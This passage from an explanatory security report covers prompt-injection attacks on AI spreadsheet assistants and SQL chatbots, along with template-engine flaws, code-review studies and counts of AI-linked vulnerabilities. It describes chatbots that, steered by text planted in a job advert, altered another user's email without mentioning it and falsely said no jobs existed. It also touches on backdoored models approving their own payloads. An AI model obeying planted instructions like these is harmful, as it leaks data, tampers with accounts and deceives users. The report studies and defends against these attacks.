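In all three products, the author model could read the sensitive data. Claude, for example, reads the cells, formulas and tabs of the open workbook. In the attacks on Claude and Ramp, the model put the confidential figures into the formula itself. An author model that received only metadata, as in Pawlak and colleagues' system, couldn't do this because it wouldn't have the figures.

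But a formula can refer to cells its author has never read, as the payroll formula for the mean does. If a formula contacts an outside server, the spreadsheet program can include the values of those cells in the request when it evaluates the formula. Older formula injection attacks already rely on this, since the attacker has usually never seen the rest of the spreadsheet.

The script in Google Sheets would also survive, because it read the workbooks itself. The model only had to start it.

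Giving the model only metadata would at least make it harder to plant instructions, because the model would no longer read every cell, but an attacker could still put them in a column name or a list of values. PromptArmor didn't test a system that works from metadata, so nobody has demonstrated this version of the attack on these products, though the argument for it depends only on how formulas work.

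### Queries that run with the website's access

In a *prompt-to-SQL injection* attack, someone's words lead a model to write a harmful database query. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, demonstrated it on a job advert website they built. A visitor asked the site's chatbot a question, and the model wrote an SQL query from the question and the database's schema. Langchain, a library that connects models to other software, ran the query and returned the results to the model, which wrote the answer.

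The chatbot's database connection could read every table and run any command. Visitors had no direct access to the database, so only a refusal by the model could stop a harmful request. With Langchain's standard instructions, the chatbot would delete a table, change someone's phone number or list every user's details when a visitor asked.

The researchers then told the model to refuse any change to the database and to show visitors only their own records. They found wording that got round both rules. Two further attacks used text planted in a job advert, which the chatbot read while answering another user's question. In one, the chatbot claimed there were no jobs. In the other, it changed a third person's email address, which would let the attacker take over that person's account, and then answered the original question without mentioning the change.

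Pedro and colleagues ran each of the seven attacks 30 times with GPT-3.5, on one or both of two kinds of chatbot. Every attack succeeded every time, except the false claim about jobs, which worked only 60% of the time on one kind. Of all the models they tried, GPT-4 resisted best. The attack on the email address failed against it, but the other attacks worked once the researchers wrote more elaborate prompts.

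The researchers measured these success rates on models from 2023, using wording they had already found to work. Current models would probably refuse more often. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) tests whether newer models, including GPT-5, stay within a user's database permissions when they write queries. A database that enforces those permissions itself doesn't rely on the model to follow them.

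Pedro and colleagues tried four defences on a bookshop application:

| Defence | What it stopped | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| A database account that can only read | Every attack that changed or deleted data | Negligible |
| Rewriting the model's query to cover only permitted records | Reading other people's data | 1.9 milliseconds |
| Giving the model the user's own data in advance, so that it needn't query for it | Reading other people's data | 0.7 milliseconds |
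| A second model that checks query results for planted instructions | Both attacks through planted text | About 0.4 seconds |

To see how rewriting works, suppose that the payroll table includes an employee number and that employee 5 gets the model to request everyone's salary. The software changes the query to:

```sql
SELECT salary FROM (
  SELECT * FROM payroll WHERE employee_id = 5
) AS own_record;
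```

The outer query still selects every salary, but the inner query gives it only one row. The first two defences don't rely on a model's judgement, so an attacker can't get around their rules by wording a request better. The second model is weaker protection because an attacker can try to mislead it too.

Keeping query results away from the author model would have stopped both attacks through job adverts, but not the direct attacks, which needed only the schema and the visitor's message.

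### A template inside a model file

In Yuan and colleagues' report system, a model writes templates in Jinja2. These templates can contain expressions, which in Jinja2's ordinary mode can reach parts of Python unrelated to formatting text, including ones that run commands on the computer.

The package llama-cpp-python, which runs language models on one's own machine, had a serious flaw, listed in the US national vulnerability database as NIST's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024). Model files can include a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. According to OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024), the package evaluated the template without the restricted mode of Jinja2, the template engine. Anyone who published a model file could therefore put a command in its template, and the command would run with the access of the person who downloaded the model and chatted with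 it. Version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw.

No model wrote the harmful template, so this case demonstrates only the engine's weakness, but a template from an author model would have had the same power. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite a documented case in which an application passed a model's reply straight to Jinja2 as a template. An attacker who could get the model to include a harmful expression in its reply could run commands on the server.

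Other developers have made the same mistake since. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the developers of vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, fixed a similar flaw in late 2025. In April 2026, the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC described another in SGLang, a program of the same kind, and said that the project's maintainers hadn't responded. According to Wiz, the flaw affects versions before 0.5.11. CERT/CC recommended using Jinja2's restricted mode, which llama-cpp-python hadn't used either two years earlier.

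### Expressions in a workflow engine

n8n is a platform for building automatic workflows, such as one that emails a report when a new file arrives. Users can write expressions in a step's settings, and n8n evaluates them. MITRE's *n8n Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Expression Injection* (2025), which covers the flaw CVE-2025-68613, explains that n8n didn't isolate these expressions well enough from the software running them. A logged-in user could write one that ran any code with the access of n8n itself. MITRE's record gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

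n8n released fixed versions, but the first fix didn't last. n8n's *Security Advisory* announced patches for further ways to escape. The Hacker News quotes Fatih Çelik, who reported the original flaw, as calling the second one "just a bypass for the initial fix". GitLab's *CVE-2026-27577* (2026) records yet another escape on 25 February, about ten weeks after the original disclosure.

n8n suggested that administrators who couldn't update immediately restrict the platform's system permissions and network access, and let only fully trusted users edit workflows. It warned that these measures wouldn't remove the risk completely.

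People wrote the harmful expressions in these cases, so these cases too show only a weakness in the engine. But n8n's advice would rule out letting an untrusted model write workflows. A company that let such a model create workflows on a vulnerable version would put it in the same position as the logged-in attacker.

On 11 March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the original flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The listing doesn't establish how many attacks there were. PromptArmor's disclosures don't provide evidence that anyone has used the spreadsheet attacks for real.

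### Choosing a defence for each engine

A company can keep an *allowlist* of functions that spreadsheet formulas may use and reject everything else. A payroll report might need only `AVERAGE`, `SUM`, `COUNT` and a few others, none of which can contact a server. Anthropic's confirmation list instead names the risky functions, so it would miss any that Anthropic overlooked. This is a concern because PromptArmor notes that several other kinds of Excel content can make network requests.

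Blocking outbound requests avoids the need to recognise each function that makes them. PromptArmor recommends that administrators restrict these requests for all Excel users in the organisation. The formula in the Claude attack would then have sent nothing, even if the user approved it. But some workbooks need live data, such as exchange rates, and a block doesn't stop an assistant from changing figures. A company's firewall might not have stopped the script in Google Sheets, because Google normally runs such scripts on its own servers.

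Databases have a well-established defence against harmful values. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into queries, recommends *parameterised queries* together with read-only access and checks on the output. A parameterised query has a placeholder where the value belongs:

```sql
SELECT AVG(salary) FROM payroll WHERE department = ?;
```

The database receives the department name separately and never evaluates it as SQL, so a name that looks like a command does no harm. This works well when a developer has written the query and users supply only the department, but it helps much less when an untrusted model writes the whole query, because the harmful part can be in the query's fixed text. A read-only account and query rewriting are more useful in that case.

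Prompts have no equivalent of SQL's placeholders. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) explains that escaping is enough for SQL because a parser processes SQL by exact rules, whereas a language model has no clear boundary between instructions and data. Limiting what the query can do is therefore safer than trying to clean everything the model reads.

An application that only displays a model's reply can insert it as a value in a fixed template, and Jinja2 will then treat it as text. A system like that of Yuan and colleagues, where the model writes the template itself, needs the restricted mode. Because n8n has had to fix such restrictions repeatedly, a careful company would also run the template engine in a sandbox with no network access.

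Approval screens depend on the user, but better design can help. A screen should show the complete formula, including any outside address, although this won't help users who can't read code. The screen should appear for every action that can send data, not only edits, and ordinary software should decide when to show it. PromptArmor suspected that a language model was making this decision in Claude for Excel, which could explain why the new warning sometimes failed to appear.

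## How well people and tools review generated code

Many of the safeguards described so far depend on someone reading the code before it runs. An approval screen in a spreadsheet, for instance, protects only users who can recognise a harmful formula. Researchers have tested how well people, and more recently models, find flaws in code.

### People looking for known flaws

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The flaws were of three types: cross-site scripting, database injection, and cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. None of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false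 ones, so some of them may just have been quicker to report a flaw.

These developers at least knew that they were looking for security flaws. In another experiment, a significant portion of the developers who missed a vulnerability found it once the researchers warned them about it, but 60 participants still missed it after the warning. A company will probably learn more by asking a reviewer whether the program could copy the payroll file than by asking whether the program looks all right.

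### What an assistant does to confidence

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, studied people who write code with a model's help and decide for themselves whether to accept it. They gave 47 people the same short programming tasks. An assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model was available to 33 of them, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web. On four of the five tasks that the researchers scored, the group with the assistant wrote secure code less often:

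| Task | Secure with the assistant | Secure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | 36% | 50% |

The fifth task, in C, gave mixed results. The percentages come from very few people, such as one out of 33 and three out of 14 on the signing task. Across all the tasks, after adjusting for experience, the difference between the groups just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Most participants were students, and Codex is long out of date.

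The results on confidence are more relevant to review, because someone who already believes that a program is secure has little reason to read it again. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Within the assisted group, people with insecure answers tended to trust the assistant more. On the folder task, their average trust rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 among people with secure answers.

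A newer experiment with professionals found the same overconfidence. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 developers completed two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot running on GPT-4o and one without AI. Copilot helped them write working code but didn't significantly improve its security. The developers knew the researchers would judge security, yet only two mentioned it in their requests to Copilot. Many didn't realise that their finished code was insecure.

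In 14 coding sessions described in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out. One saw that the assistant's code took a user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile by changing a number. The other asked the assistant whether there were more security concerns. The remaining 12 either didn't review for security or were satisfied with vulnerable code.

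### Whether the AI label matters

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used an eye tracker to test whether 32 practitioners read code more carefully when they believed that a model wrote it. The participants reviewed four Python files written by people, in which the researchers had labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants' eyes rested on labelled code for up to 60% longer, but they didn't scan it any more thoroughly. The researchers had put faults in the files but didn't measure how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

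In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision to a piece of code. According to a summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), the label "human" or "AI" had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), the code author's supposed job title biased reviewers' ratings, but a note about AI use did not.

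Developers' own accounts suggest a bigger difference. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes than human-written ones. If they still had doubts, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, and 19.4% said they would block a human-written one. But in a survey of 116 people for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% said they read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and nearly everyone had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

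Both surveys could be right. Rahman and colleagues asked about formal reviews, where a developer approves a change to a shared project. Someone who asks a model for a quick payroll analysis is more like the people in the second survey, who ran code for themselves.

### How well models review patches

Models now do some of this reviewing. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. Every patch passed the benchmark's original tests. By stricter tests and a later check of the labels, 55 of the patches were wrong and 35 were correct. The reviewing model could read the whole project and run its own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering:

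| Model and effort | Wrong patches stopped | Correct patches stopped | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 33% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus, high | 55% | 6% | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet, low | 35% | 6% | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet, high | 51% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku, low | 22% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku, high | 49% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

Shen and colleagues count about one in six AI-written Django patches that pass the original tests as wrong. Even the best reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong patches. If a project merged only the patches that Opus accepted at high effort, its share of correct patches would rise from 83% to 91%. That is useful at 12 cents a review, but 9% of the merged patches would still be wrong.

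The reviewers may be better than these figures suggest, because some of the stricter tests may be too strict. A model compared the tests with the original bug reports and judged that only 6 of the 55 wrong patches clearly failed to do something the report asked for. It judged that for 32 of the patches, the test checked behaviour that the report didn't require. All the reviewers did better on the patches that clearly broke a requirement.

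The experiment also tested correctness, not security. The reviewer was instructed to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect, and to treat security remarks as feedback. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which uses an AI reviewer in its own product, though the results were not favorable to AI reviewers.

Static analysers check every line without tiring as a human reader does, but they recognise only the patterns they are built to detect. The benchmarks showed that they can miss most of the flaws in a sample.

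### Most alerts are false when flaws are rare

A detection rate doesn't tell a company how often an alert will be real, because that also depends on how common flaws are. Suppose 1 procedure in 1,000 contains a flaw, and a reviewer catches 90% of the flawed ones but also flags 5% of the sound ones. Among 100,000 procedures:

- 100 are flawed, and the reviewer flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are sound, and the reviewer flags 4,995 of them.

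That makes 5,085 alerts, of which 90 are real, or about 1 in 57. A person who spent three minutes on each alert would need about 254 hours to check them all. Ten flawed procedures would still get through. With Opus's rates at high effort, only about 1 alert in 106 would be real.

The same reviewer's alerts are far more likely to be correct when flaws are common. If one procedure in six is flawed, 78% of the alerts are real. Review with a 5% false-alarm rate is therefore much better suited to finding ordinary mistakes, which appeared in a large share of the benchmark programs, than to finding a hidden payload that appears once in thousands of requests.

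If 1 program in 1,000 has a flaw, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alerts to be real. Small tests can't establish a rate that low. The security scan that Trooskens and colleagues tested raised no false alarms on 20 harmless programs, but a scan that wrongly flags 14% of harmless programs would also raise none in about one such test in twenty. Shen and colleagues tested only 35 correct patches, which is also too few.

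### When the reviewer resembles the author

A model that reviews its own code might miss a flaw for the same reason it introduced the flaw. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports an experiment on 89 programs that models had written and a logic solver had proved vulnerable. Researchers gave each program back to the model that wrote it and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable and missed 19, or 21%.

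So the models could often recognize a flaw that they hadn't avoided while writing the code. This fits the results of Wu and colleagues, who got much more secure code from some agents by adding one sentence about security. Self-review is therefore a useful check on unintentional mistakes. But every program in the experiment was vulnerable, so a model that flagged every program would have scored 100%, and the experiment couldn't measure the false-alarm rate.

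It also doesn't show how much a second model would add, which depends on whether the two models miss the same flaws. If each misses 20% of flaws, 4% get past both when their misses are unrelated, and 20% when they miss the same ones. Running one model twice probably adds little. Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 patches a second time at high effort, and none of its verdicts changed.

A reviewing model that differs from the one that wrote the code should share fewer of its weaknesses, but models trained on similar data may still have some in common. Chen and colleagues found that cues in code that misled one such model often misled others.

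Reviewers can also make mistakes by relying on memory. Django is public, and Opus could reproduce many of the project's real fixes without seeing the code. In reviews where it seemed to rely on a remembered fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in other reviews. Harder patches might explain part of the difference. This problem shouldn't arise with a company's private payroll procedure, which has no published fix to remember.

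None of this covers code written to fool the reviewer. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a model's average accuracy at detecting deliberately harmful security patches was 55.4%, where random guessing would score 50%. A backdoored model would also be a poor reviewer of its own code, since the training that taught it to write a payload could also have taught it to approve one.

### Three minutes or twenty hours

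The length of a program largely determines whether a person can review it properly. MacIver (2016), in a blog post on code review, puts the point at which reviews become less useful at about 200 lines, and writes that their effectiveness falls sharply as the time approaches an hour. Taken together, these limits suggest a pace of roughly 200 lines an hour. This isn't a measured inspection rate, but it gives a sense of scale:

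| Program | At 200 lines an hour | At 77 lines in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-line analysis program | 3 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| Generated source tree of 4,000 lines | 20 hours | 8.7 hours |

The second pace comes from Khojah and colleagues, who allowed up to ten minutes for files that averaged 77 lines. Ten minutes was a time limit, so it doesn't show that reviewers can find the faults that quickly. At the slower pace, reviewing the source tree would take half a working week, in at least 20 sessions if the one-hour limit is right. A tree of that size is realistic, since agents in Wu and colleagues' largest tasks replaced 4,120 lines on average.

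Field data suggest that few teams have that kind of time to spare. Shen and colleagues cite two figures:

- In 806 open-source projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor, the number of lines added rose by 281% in the first month, although the increase faded after two months.
- In data from more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily spent 91% more time reviewing each *pull request*, a proposed change that someone has to approve before it joins the project.

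The figures agree in direction, but they come from different groups, so multiplying them together would not give a reliable total workload. Shen and colleagues also mention a developer who used an agent to match three years of their own earlier pull requests in three days.

Some generated code enters codebases without human review. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of software repositories in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review, and people often guided the agent instead of independently inspecting its code. In 41% of the sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code. The agents stopped to ask the user a clarifying question in only 3% of turns.

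Changes that mention security seem to get more attention. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, identified 1,293 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 written by agents. Projects merged these less often than other agent-written changes and took longer to review them. But according to *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), projects still merged many agent-written security patches that contained known types of weakness, while rejecting others over minor issues.

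A payload in an ordinary analysis program wouldn't get the extra attention that a security change gets. For example, neither a request for a mean salary nor the program that computes it looks like a security change.

### Vulnerabilities that reached published software

Some flaws get past review and end up in public databases of vulnerabilities. Since May 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech have tried to count those that AI coding tools introduced. Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* explains the method:

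1. Software collects published vulnerability reports and looks for the change that fixed each flaw.
2. It uses the project's version history to find the earlier change that introduced the faulty lines.
3. It checks that earlier change for traces of about 40 AI tools, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address.
4. A language model studies the fix and judges whether the AI-written change really caused the vulnerability.

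Georgia Tech researchers traced 6 vulnerabilities published in January 2026 to AI tools, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* gives 74 confirmed cases in total, 14 of them critical. The project's dashboard, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, lists 78 cases up to 24 March 2026.

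The count of 74 cases is almost certainly too low, because the method finds only changes that still carry an AI tool's traces. Hanqing Zhao of Georgia Tech gave the example of OpenClaw in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. This AI agent software has more than 300 published security reports and appears to be largely AI-written, but the researchers could confidently link only about 20 of those reports to AI. Zhao estimated that the true total is 5 to 10 times the number detected, or roughly 370 to 740 cases. The method also needs a published fix, which only 24% of the 46,831 reports on the dashboard have.

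Errors could also occur in the other direction. A language model makes the final judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that it may misclassify borderline cases.

Even a complete count wouldn't show how often AI-written code is vulnerable, because that rate also depends on how much AI-written code people have published. If the amount tripled and its quality stayed the same, the number of vulnerabilities would probably triple too. The count also isn't a sound basis for ranking the tools. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot account for most of the cases, but Zhao says this is partly because they leave the clearest traces.

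Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* plots all published vulnerabilities by month and finds that their growth sped up in October 2022, before AI coding agents were in wide use. AI-linked cases rose much more steeply, from 6 to 35 in two months, but that rise could reflect more AI-written code, clearer traces of AI use or worse code.

### Why the public record and the benchmarks differ

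The few dozen published vulnerabilities suggest a much lower rate of insecure code than benchmarks in which 13% to 64% of a leading model's programs worked but were insecure. Studies of code on GitHub found rates in between. According to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), an analysis of 7,703 files attributed to AI tools found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of them, with the highest rates in Python. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites a study that found weaknesses in 29.5% of Copilot-written Python snippets and 24.2% of JavaScript ones.

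Much of the gap comes from what each method counts. Benchmark designers choose tasks in which a particular flaw is likely, whereas ordinary files include a lot of code with nothing to attack. A vulnerability enters the public record only if someone finds it, reports it and considers it worth publishing. This mostly happens with widely used software, so a flaw in one company's payroll program is unlikely to appear in the record.

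The types of flaw match better than the totals. Georgia Tech's examples include command injection, login bypasses, and flaws that let an attacker choose where a server sends requests. Agents also did badly on injection, access control and server requests in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. But Georgia Tech's examples don't include log injection, which nearly every model gets wrong in tests. A forged log entry usually does less damage than a stolen account, so people may be less likely to report one.

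These figures don't show that people would have done better. Mousavi and colleagues cite a study that gave Copilot the beginning of code in which human developers had introduced a vulnerability. Copilot reproduced the vulnerability in about a third of cases.

### Reading a short procedure once

Someone who favours splitting the work could reply that most of this evidence comes from large software projects. An author model's procedure can be ten lines long, and once a person has approved it, the executor can run the same text for years. If a company runs a payroll report every month for five years, a three-minute review works out at three seconds per run. Someone reviewing a model's direct answers would have to check each of the 60 reports.

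This is a good argument when the procedure is short and stays fixed. A command that copies a file is hard to overlook in ten lines, and the results of Singh and colleagues suggest that people judge simple code better than complex code. Because the procedure needs review only once, the company can also add a second reader or an AI reviewer at high effort. It can then store a fingerprint of the approved text and refuse to run anything that doesn't match.

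Reviewers have to be able to read code, and many of the people who would benefit most from an author model can't. Even a short procedure can be hard to review, because one line can hold a long database query or call a package with thousands of lines that nobody has read. A ten-line limit helps only if the procedure calls only functions the company already trusts.

The advantage of a quick check disappears when a program is long enough to take 20 hours to read. Dividing it into parts may help. In *The effects of change-decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018) note hints from earlier qualitative studies that reviewers find logically divided changes easier. But a malicious author could spread a payload over several parts that each look harmless. For long programs, a sandbox or a machine-checked proof about files and network access is a better first defence, because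 neither depends on a reader's attention.

Frequent regeneration is a less obvious problem. Suppose each new version has a 2% chance of containing a flaw, and review misses half of the flaws. A version then has a 1% chance of being flawed and getting approved. A company that keeps one version takes that risk once. If it has the model write a new version every month for five years, and the versions are independent, the chance that at least one flawed version gets through is

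1 − (1 − 0.01)⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

Reviewers may read the thirtieth version of a procedure less carefully than the first, particularly if the previous 29 were fine. A company can avoid much of this problem by regenerating a procedure only when it has to and showing the reviewer only the lines that changed.

A fixed procedure can become wrong without changing, for example when the payroll file switches from annual to monthly salaries. It can also become unsafe if the company starts letting contractors fill in the department field, because the text it writes to a log may then come from an attacker. The reviewer approved the program for the data and users of that time, so a change in either calls for a new review, even though comparing the code would show no difference.
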